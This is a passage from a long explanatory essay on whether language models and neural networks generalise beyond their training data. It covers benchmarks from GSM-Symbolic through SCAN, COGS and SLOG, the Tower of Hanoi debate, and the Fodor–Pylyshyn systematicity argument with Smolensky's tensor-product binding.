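Language models raise the same question, because many of the problems used to test them are on the web with their answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, examined GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The researchers turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the reasoning required.

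Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. For some small models, accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points between sets of 100 versions. GPT-4o, among the strongest models at the time, lost less than a point on average. A drop of a few points is weak evidence of memorisation, since new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

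A second experiment had much larger effects when it added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted these five from the total. Accuracy fell for every model, by up to 65 percentage points. It fell by 17.5 points even for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The models may have learned the shortcut of using every number in a problem, because school problems seldom contain a number that the solution doesn't use.

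These results describe models from 2024. Even then, the best ones handled new names and numbers well, though they struggled when a problem included an irrelevant clause. Many readers nonetheless took the results as proof that language models imitate reasoning without doing any.

### Errors in the middle of a solution

*Fragile Thoughts* (March 2026) covers thirteen models, most of them newer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave each model a GSM8K problem and the beginning of a worked solution, and had it write the rest. They compared accuracy after a correct beginning with accuracy after an altered one, using 100 problems for each of five alterations.

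| Alteration | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 50–60% in small models, far less in large ones |
| Changed units | a jogging time in seconds, when the question is about hours | over 5% even in mid-sized models |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 3/4 × 4000 = −8528" | about 10% in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
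| Missing steps | a jump from the first step to "Therefore, the answer is" | about 10% in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
| Irrelevant additions | remarks about a character's year of birth | 0–6%, even in the smallest models |

Larger models were much less affected by wrong calculations, but size helped less with changed units, where the altered step is still correct. For example, a step might correctly give the total length of eight 30-minute runs as 14,400 seconds, so the model only has to convert the total to hours.

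Some of these differences are small for samples of 100 problems, where the measured accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about two points. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the large and small models also differ in training and maker, and the sizes of the closed models are outside estimates. The result for irrelevant additions may overstate the models' robustness. In the paper's example, the padded solution still includes the final answer, so the model could copy it, which makes the padding an easier distraction than Oliver's small kiwis.

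Other research that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal review is also mixed. One group found language models surprisingly robust to spelling errors and synonyms. Another found that changes in format, word order or language could lower performance by up to 40 percentage points, and that smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions outright, so researchers at Google measured how consistently the models answer them correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

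The prompts form 136 families of four. The researchers began each family with a new question, which they kept only if it was easy to explain, required no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer the question correctly. The other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Seventy-nine families use images and 57 use only text, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The models answered without web search or code.

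The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. A much stricter one is family pass^4. If a model answers the four prompts in a family correctly with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and its attempts are independent, then its chance of passing that family is

p₁⁴ × p₂⁴ × p₃⁴ × p₄⁴

The model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which means 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient and gives credit for success within four attempts.

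The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the 18 models, with 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five models did much better, so their errors must cluster in certain families. Rojas points out that even rare errors matter when a model works alone through a long task. With a 3% chance of error at each step, a 23-step task is slightly more likely than not to include an error.

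A model can score low on family pass^4 because it is brittle or because it is unreliable. Suppose a brittle model always answers three prompts in a family correctly and always fails the fourth, while an unreliable model has a 75% chance of answering each prompt correctly. Both score 75% on pass@1. On family pass^4, the brittle model scores 0 and the unreliable one scores about 1%, because 0.75¹⁶ is about 0.01. Only separate success rates for each prompt would distinguish the two. The top models' perfect scores on family pass@4 suggest that they could solve these tasks but did so inconsistently.

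The researchers selected questions that had already caused failures, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. The scores also don't show that people are more accurate. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the top models scored 96% to 98%. People may make different kinds of mistakes on these questions, such as lapses of attention.

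Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with images led to errors at least about twice as often as prompts without them. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Only three of the 136 families involve ordinary arithmetic, the subject of the 2024 tests. This is indirect evidence that the newest models seldom fail at it, although the researchers may also have written fewer questions of that kind.

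### Uneven ability

The same generation of models does original mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026, and contrasts such successes with an Apple study in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on simple puzzles. In June the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the First Proof test (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In November, four days before Humanity's First Exam came out, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

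The correct proofs and the miscounted mugs are both evidence of what the models can do, so neither should be explained away, whether by calling the miscounts slips in a model that really understands or by calling the proofs imitation. A correct proof is still correct if the model that wrote it miscounts mugs, but that model is a poor choice for counting stock.

Much of the contrast comes from how people score the two activities, so the same model could look brilliant at one and careless at the other. A mathematician needs one correct proof and can throw away the failures, especially if a computer checks each attempt. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. In Humanity's First Exam, a single wrong answer out of 16 loses the whole family.

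The way problems are selected widens the gap further. The open problems that make the news are ones that models solved, while the prompts in Humanity's First Exam are derived from ones that models failed. First Proof is a fairer sample in this respect, because the organisers fixed the ten problems in advance and the failures count too.

The conditions also differ. Alpöge guided Claude through parts of the proof, and mathematicians often give models tools and a lot of computing time. In Humanity's First Exam, the models had to answer in a single turn without tools. The form of the input may also matter. A theorem comes as text, which a model can reread and check line by line. A photograph must first be turned from pixels into numbers by one part of the model, and if that step loses the information about which mug is steaming, more reasoning cannot recover it. This would fit the small benefit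 of extra reasoning on images, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

The problems that are hardest for a model need not be the hardest for people. The 15-puzzle model, for example, could not finish a board that was one move from completion. In that case, however, the researcher knew exactly what the training data contained.

### Unknown training data

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the training data for their strongest commercial models, so outsiders can't say with confidence that a given test is out-of-distribution. A high score might come from good generalisation or from thousands of similar examples in training. Failures are just as ambiguous. For example, a model that miscounts coffee mugs in a picture may be failing on a familiar kind of input, since such pictures are common on the web.

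Keeping test questions secret solves part of this problem. Google has withheld 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam so that developers cannot train on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) distinguish sample contamination, where the training data include copies of test items, from domain contamination, where the data include other items of the same kind. Secrecy protects against sample contamination, but a developer could still train a model on millions of other counting problems, which would raise its score even if its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks had not changed. Published failures encourage this because they give developers a list of things to fix. Google is also running a public competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

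Outsiders can still test a model for brittleness without knowing its training data, but if it passes, they cannot tell whether it has learned a general rule or was trained on enough similar cases. To find out, researchers have to control the training data, as they did with CLIP. For combinations of familiar parts, they can do this by training smaller networks on data they design.

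## Can networks recombine what they have learned?

The best-known tests of recombination use small artificial datasets, so researchers know exactly which combinations a network has seen. The researchers divide the data so that every component appears in training but some combinations appear only in the test. Each way of dividing the data is called a "split".

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of commands. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write out the matching actions.

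| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. A short list of rules generates all of them, so anyone who worked out the rules could carry out any command. Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

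In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands and were tested on the rest. The best configuration got 99.8% right. One configuration still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, but its accuracy fell to about 5% when it trained on 1%. This is a success at recombination, but a modest one, because even when the networks trained on only 2% of the commands, every test command was either familiar or made of two familiar commands joined by "and" or "after".

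The split with a new verb is much harder. The networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of longer commands. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", a task similar to Evans's test, which uses a new name. The best configuration got 1.2% right.

When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%. The difference is that the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on examples that combined it with other actions. JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". In one network, the representations of "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, while no other command had a similarity to "jump" above 0.15.

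The networks may have failed because the training data never showed that "jump" behaves like "run", so Lake and Baroni added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with eight of these commands and to 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed dozens of examples. Lake and Baroni expected a person to need only one, though they did not test people.

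In the length split, training commands required at most 22 actions and test commands required 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the experimenters gave the network the number of actions to write, so a large part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right length.

### CFQ and COGS

Each SCAN split tests one difference that the experimenters chose by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a general way to make the combinations in the training and test sets as different as possible while keeping the parts alike. They generated a dataset called CFQ, which contains about 240,000 questions, many about films, each paired with a database query. In a simplified example, a model would train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?"

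In CFQ, the parts are the rules that generate the questions, and the combinations are the ways in which those rules fit together. If a combination k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

D is 0 if the sets have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the parts, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets symmetrically. For the combinations, they set it to 0.1, which makes D depend mainly on whether a test combination occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two combinations and one makes up 90% of the test set. If it makes up 10% of the training set, D is about 0.15, but if it never occurs in training, D is about 0.87.

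A program then sorted questions into training and test sets, raising the divergence of the combinations to about 0.7 while keeping that of the parts at 0.02 or below. Three architectures scored 97% to 99% on random splits but 15% to 19% on these. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence of the combinations grew. That divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. One network, for example, left out "executive produced" from a question about who had executive produced and edited three films.

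Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. On ordinary test sentences the networks scored 96% to 99%, and on the generalisation set they averaged 16% to 35%.

That average combines very different scores on two kinds of case. Eighteen of the 21 cases require lexical generalisation, where a familiar word appears in a familiar kind of sentence but in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is the subject of a verb in training and the object in the test. The other three require structural generalisation, where the arrangement of phrases is itself new. In one, the network trains on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and has to interpret "The cake on the table burned",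 where the longer phrase is the subject. In the other two, phrases nest more deeply than in training. Scores on all three were zero or close to it. A network with five times as many parameters did no better. Training on a hundred examples of each new word, instead of one, helped only with the lexical cases.

### Better training settings

Some of these failures came from how the researchers had trained the networks. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) re-examined the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on several of these tests. On COGS, Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the loss on a set of ordinary sentences no longer improved. Networks become almost perfect on ordinary sentences early, but their accuracy on new combinations can keep rising long afterwards. Removing the stopping rule alone raised the transformer's generalisation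 score on COGS from 35% to 65%, and changes to other settings brought it to 81%.

All these versions did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. This is another case of underspecification. Changing only the random starting point of the original COGS program could lower its generalisation score to 2.5%. Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalisation scores to find out which settings worked, and they warned that this risks tuning a network to that particular test.

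Another change was to how transformers represent word order. A transformer processes all its input words in parallel, so designers have to encode each word's position. An absolute encoding marks a word as, say, the 23rd, while a relative encoding records how far apart two words are. If no training answer has more than 22 actions, a longer answer requires absolute positions that the network has never used. With relative encodings and the same parameters in every layer, a transformer trained on SCAN answers of up to 26 actions got all the longer ones right.

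With the original limit of 22 actions, however, it got only 20% right. The lower limit removes some combinations of words from the training data, and about 80% of the test commands contain one of them. These missing combinations were still a main obstacle, though length no longer was. On the hard CFQ splits, the new settings raised average accuracy only from 19% to 20%.

The improvement on COGS was also narrow, because it came entirely from lexical cases. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists the results by case. The transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored 95% on the 18 lexical cases and 0% on the three structural ones, which averages to its overall score of 81%.

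Wu and colleagues blame part of the remaining failure on the output format. COGS numbers each variable by its word's position in the sentence and counts a formula as wrong if the numbers differ, even when the meaning is the same. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only late in the training sentences, the network gets no examples that pair such a phrase with a low-numbered variable. When they rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, even basic networks began to get structural items right, although the revised test remained hard. The format can't explain every failure, though. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of errors on deeply nested sentences had the right structure but the wrong numbers, while in 90% the output ended too early.

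### Breaking a command into smaller ones

A large language model may need no further training for these tests. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on SCAN with worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples showed how to break a command into pieces. For instance, "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". Another 14 showed how to translate commands into actions. The model translated the pieces in order, and each answer was added to the prompt for the next.

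This method got 99.7% of the length split right. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, scored 16.2% with the same 14 translation examples but without first breaking the problem down. SCAN had been public for years and may have been in GPT-3's training data, but memorised answers would have helped with both prompts. The model could evidently translate the parts and combine them, but it lacked a plan for dividing up the task, which the researchers supplied.

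Ordinary English is harder to split into parts, because the meaning of a phrase can depend on the words around it. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a model first analysed the grammar of each sentence. A program used that analysis to choose relevant examples for the prompt, and the model then translated a series of increasingly complex sentences. This raised accuracy on the hard CFQ splits to 95%, using examples drawn from about 1% of the training data. Accuracy on COGS reached 99.2%.

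Drozdov and colleagues' COGS figure comes from a simpler output format without variables. Wu and colleagues showed that this format loses information. Its representation of "A zebra needs to walk" could also mean that one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. Wu and colleagues therefore call the high scores on this version partly illusory.

The prompting results show that large models can do these tasks, but they can't show whether a network can learn to recombine parts from data that lack the combinations. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of English, surely including sentences in which phrases like "the cake on the table" were subjects, so such combinations were missing only from the examples in the prompt.

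### What stayed hard

Most COGS items are lexical, so Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) built a successor, *SLOG*, with 17 structural cases and 1,000 test sentences for each. Its training sentences contain phrases nested up to two levels deep or exactly four levels deep. The test covers level three, between the trained depths, and levels five to twelve, beyond them.

Li and colleagues compared AM-Parser, a system with built-in structure, with two transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, Google's T5 and Meta's first LLaMA. In AM-Parser, a neural network labels each word with how it can combine with other words, and hand-written rules then assemble the formula. The transformers scored about 40%, and AM-Parser scored 70.8%.

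Two systems from 2026 combine learning and design. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) replaced the assembly rules with a small network that repeatedly updates each word from its immediate neighbours. This system scored 67.3%. Three months later, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) returned to fixed rules but used a grammar whose labels specify whether a word combines with what is on its left or on its right. That system scored 90.7%.

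| Type of sentence | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Learned assembly (April 2026) | Left–right grammar (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "in the box on the mat" phrases, 3 levels | 93.1% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| The same, 5–12 levels | 16.6% | 20.6% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Clauses inside clauses ("the cat that the dog chased"), 5–12 levels | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| "The cake on the table burned" | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% | 0% | 94.5% |
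| "The cat that froze smiled" | 0.2% | 29.5% | 55.8% | 4.7% | 52.0% |
| "… the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| All 17 cases | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 90.7% |

The first two rows show the clearest result for the transformers, which handled an unseen depth almost perfectly when it lay between two depths from training but mostly failed beyond the deepest one. The deepest sentences are also too hard for people, who seldom manage more than two clauses embedded in the middle of others, but people easily understand "The cake on the table burned".

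The last row of sentences shows that built-in rules can also make a system brittle. AM-Parser scored 0% there because its rules cannot express the construction, so no amount of training would have helped. The better grammar is not the only reason for the 90.7% score. With the same pretrained language network as AM-Parser, Wei's left–right grammar scored 75.9%, and its lead over AM-Parser was smaller than the variation between training runs. Replacing that network with a stronger one added 15 points.

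The system with learned assembly showed most clearly how results depend on what the training data covers. When Wei sorted its answers by grammatical pattern, it got every sentence of a given pattern right or every one wrong. Its score of 41.4% on one type of question combined patterns at 100% with patterns at 0%. It failed on "The cake on the table burned" because phrases such as "on the table" had appeared only after the verb in the training sentences. Wei similarly attributes the failures on questions to the training set containing none. That explanation is doubtful, since Li and colleagues list "What did Emma see?" among their training sentences. The system also had more help than its title suggests, because Wei trained it on grammatical labels and the steps for combining them.

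Deeper transformers, with up to 32 layers, still scored near zero on the structural cases in COGS, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025). So did a network trained by meta-learning, which means practising on many small made-up tasks, although it got more than 99% of the lexical items right.

The T5 and LLaMA results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, but there is newer evidence that depth still causes difficulty. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) gave language models the grammar of an unfamiliar command language in the prompt and asked them to use it. The models usually followed the grammar, but as the nesting deepened, their commands stopped meaning what the instructions required. They also relied heavily on familiar keywords, which suggests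 that they were partly guessing the rules from the words' usual meanings.

### How errors add up

In tasks with many steps, such as those with deep nesting, errors accumulate whether or not the combinations are new. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. A model that can do every step may therefore still fail most long tasks.

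The formula assumes that one error ruins the result and that nobody corrects it. Suppose instead that a checker examines each step, catches 90% of the errors and makes the model try again, and that it never rejects a correct step. With p = 0.99, the share of accepted steps that are wrong falls to

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A fairly ordinary checker has done as much as a tenfold reduction in the model's errors. If a model writes a proof in Lean, for example, an invalid step can cost time but cannot slip through. Models also notice some errors without help, as the large ones often did with the wrong calculations in *Fragile Thoughts*.

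Checking works less well when the errors aren't independent. Zhou and colleagues' method failed on only 13 commands in the length split, and in six of them the model misinterpreted "twice" or "thrice" after "around". A second copy of the same model might well fail to catch the same mistake, and adding more steps or votes doesn't fix a rule that the model has learned wrongly.

### Multiplication and puzzles

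*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on problems that take many steps to solve. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. GPT-3, after training on a very large number of multiplication problems, was almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from training and had not learned a general procedure. The GPT-4 figure is now of historical interest, but the GPT-3 experiment resembles SCAN's length split and had the same outcome in a much larger model.

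Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper that drew wide attention. They gave the models puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

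On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and produced less text. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a larger puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three objections. First, a full answer to a large puzzle can exceed the amount of text a model may write. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat carries pairs of people under certain restrictions, had no solution, but the experimenters still marked the models as failing them. Third, when Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the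 moves for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves, they could write one.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it affects only one of the four puzzle types. Output limits explain less than they seem to, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution fits within the limit. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, that is around 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Compounding errors are a better explanation. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would finish only 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 0.03% of 13-disk ones. On a graph, the share of puzzles it solved would seem to collapse suddenly, even though its accuracy on each move had not changed.

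A correct program is evidence that a model has learned the procedure. If the model also lists all 1,023 moves correctly, that shows it can carry out the procedure without running code. The Apple experiment tested whether models could produce the list, so it is weak evidence about whether they had learned the procedure. The distinction matters less in practice than it did, since a current model that is allowed to run code can write the program and execute it.

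Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, showed how far checking can extend the second ability too. Their system used a small model without long reasoning to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no errors. Each call to the model produced a single move from the current position, and the system chose each one by a vote among several calls. As with SCAN, people had divided the task into pieces and supplied the strategy, so the result isn't evidence that the model could have organised the work itself. It does show that a language model can carry out a long procedure reliably when the work is arranged this way.

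### Step-by-step reasoning on new tasks

Writing out the steps might help a model handle unfamiliar problems, or it might work only when the steps resemble those in training. The training data of commercial models are secret, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task. The models transformed short strings of letters and wrote out the intermediate results. For example, one transformation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moved every letter one position along the string.

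The researchers then changed the combination of transformations, the length of the problem or the format of the question, one at a time. The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply under each kind of change. They often produced fluent steps that followed a familiar pattern instead of the one the question required. A little further training on the new kind of problem restored much of the lost accuracy, as the extra "jump" commands had done in SCAN.

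The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. Training on only a couple of transformations does little to make a model learn them as parts that can be combined in any order, whereas a large commercial model has been trained on millions of procedures combined in different ways. The experiment does show that writing out steps is not enough by itself to produce recombination. The models had learned what a solution looks like, and when given a new combination, they wrote something that only resembled one.

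## Why do some researchers say structure must be built in, and why do others disagree?

The dispute was originally about the human mind. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists proposed that thinking consists of activity passing through networks of simple units, without stored symbols or rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could not explain how people think. Engineers now ask whether they have to design structure into a network or can leave it to training, but they still use many of the same arguments.

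### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbol system explains why. If general rules put thoughts together out of symbols, these two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
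3. A network does not explain why. It can contain a unit that stands for "John loves the girl" and no unit that stands for "the girl loves John".
4. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level of description that deals with thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a native English speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can always say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas someone who learned English from a phrase book might only know how to say the first. They bet that the same is true of animals, so an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

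They accepted that a network can be systematic, since a designer could add a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". But a theory of the mind would then have to explain why every brain follows this pattern, and the only mechanism they knew of that would ensure it was a symbol system.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because using symbols doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A symbolic program could store the 100 sentences of Evans's toy language as 100 separate entries, or a programmer could write a rule that allows "John" only as a subject. The symbolic explanation also has to assume that rules apply to whole categories, such as nouns. Connectionists can make a comparable assumption about networks, which would then be systematic too.

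### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that building a systematic network would not prove connectionists right. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with its own grammar, it only describes the hardware on which the symbols run and is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

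An engineer who wants reliable translations need not worry about the second half of the dilemma, and would be glad to have a network that implements a symbol system, particularly if training produced it. But symbolic programs can be brittle too. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves report the common complaint that a rule-based program usually does nothing when an input fails to match its stored patterns, while a person would do something reasonable. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky therefore wanted more than an implementation. He wrote that a network that merely ran a symbolic program might be faster and survive hardware faults, but would be "just as brittle".

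In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) objects that the original argument proves too much. It starts with networks in which each unit stands for one concept, and relies on the claim that spreading a concept over many units makes no difference. If the argument were right, no network could have structured representations, even one that implements a symbol system. Everyone in the dispute agrees that such implementations are possible, so the claim that spreading makes no difference must be wrong. In a spread-out pattern, the code for "John" can change with John's position in the sentence. Chalmers adds that this allows a network to have compositional structure but does not guarantee it.

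### Binding words to roles

Smolensky worked out a specific code of this kind. Adding up one vector, or list of numbers, for each word doesn't record who chases whom. Giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated codes would fix that, but it wouldn't solve the systematicity problem, since a network could have either code without the other. It would also be wasteful, because 10,000 nouns in 10 roles would need 100,000 codes.

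*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses one vector for each word, called the filler, and one for each position, called the role. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network forms their tensor product f ⊗ r, a grid of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. It then adds up the grids to represent the whole sentence. The 10,000 nouns and 10 roles now need only 10,010 vectors.

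Leaving out the verb, a two-dimensional version of "cats chase dogs" could use these vectors:

cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |

For "dogs chase cats", the rows of the sum are (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two sentences have different codes.

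To recover the subject, the network needs a vector whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. Here that vector is (½, ½). Its dot products with the two rows are

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 and ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1

which gives (2, 1), the vector for cats. The vector (½, −½) recovers (1, 3), the vector for dogs, in the same way. These are only weighted sums, which a single layer of a network can compute.

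Smolensky proved that the recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles, so adding the verb would require vectors with more dimensions. He also analysed a simpler method that uses the role vector itself to read out the filler. If the roles are not at right angles, the result includes some of the other filler. For example, if the roles have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, reading out the subject of "cats chase dogs" would give cats + 0.6 × dogs, or (2.6, 2.8).

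The grids grow with each level of nesting. If each word has 100 numbers and each role has 10, binding a word to a role takes a grid of 1,000 numbers. Binding the result to a second role, as when a clause sits inside another clause, takes 10,000.

Smolensky's construction answers the charge that a network's representations cannot have parts, but it does not explain why a network would adopt this code, since he designed it by hand. Fodor (1997) still rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. He and McLaughlin had objected in 1990 that the parts of such a sum are not really present. In a written formula, the word "cats" is on the page and can have effects of its own, while none of the numbers 3, 1, 4 and −2 stands for cats. That may matter for the philosophy of mind, but it makes little practical difference if the next layer can recover the word with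 a few multiplications.

Millière and Buckner, in *The AI Compositionality Debate*, describe a position between the two halves of the dilemma. A network might have parts and ways to combine them that serve the same function as symbols without being discrete. Because its codes vary continuously, what it learns about one word could carry over to words with similar codes, unlike in a system of arbitrary symbols. They argue that a successful network's behaviour alone cannot show whether it works this way or implements a language of thought.

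### The case for designing structure in

More recent arguments for built-in structure are mostly about learning. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that reasoning and language depend on operations over variables. The rule x = y + 2 holds for every value of y, so a system that can bind a value to y can apply the rule to new numbers. Ordinary layered networks need large samples to approximate such a rule. Marcus concludes that AI needs machinery for variables alongside deep learning, which he considers excellent for recognising syllables and objects.

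In a well-known example of this difficulty from his earlier work, a network has to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1011, it is likely to answer 1010. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the activity that passes through it, so if the last input is always 0, the connections that lead from it never change.

A program that copies its input doesn't have this problem. But the designer could solve it without symbols, by making the network use the same connections for every digit. The network would then learn from the other positions how to copy a 1. So the example supports building in some structure, though much less than a full symbol system.

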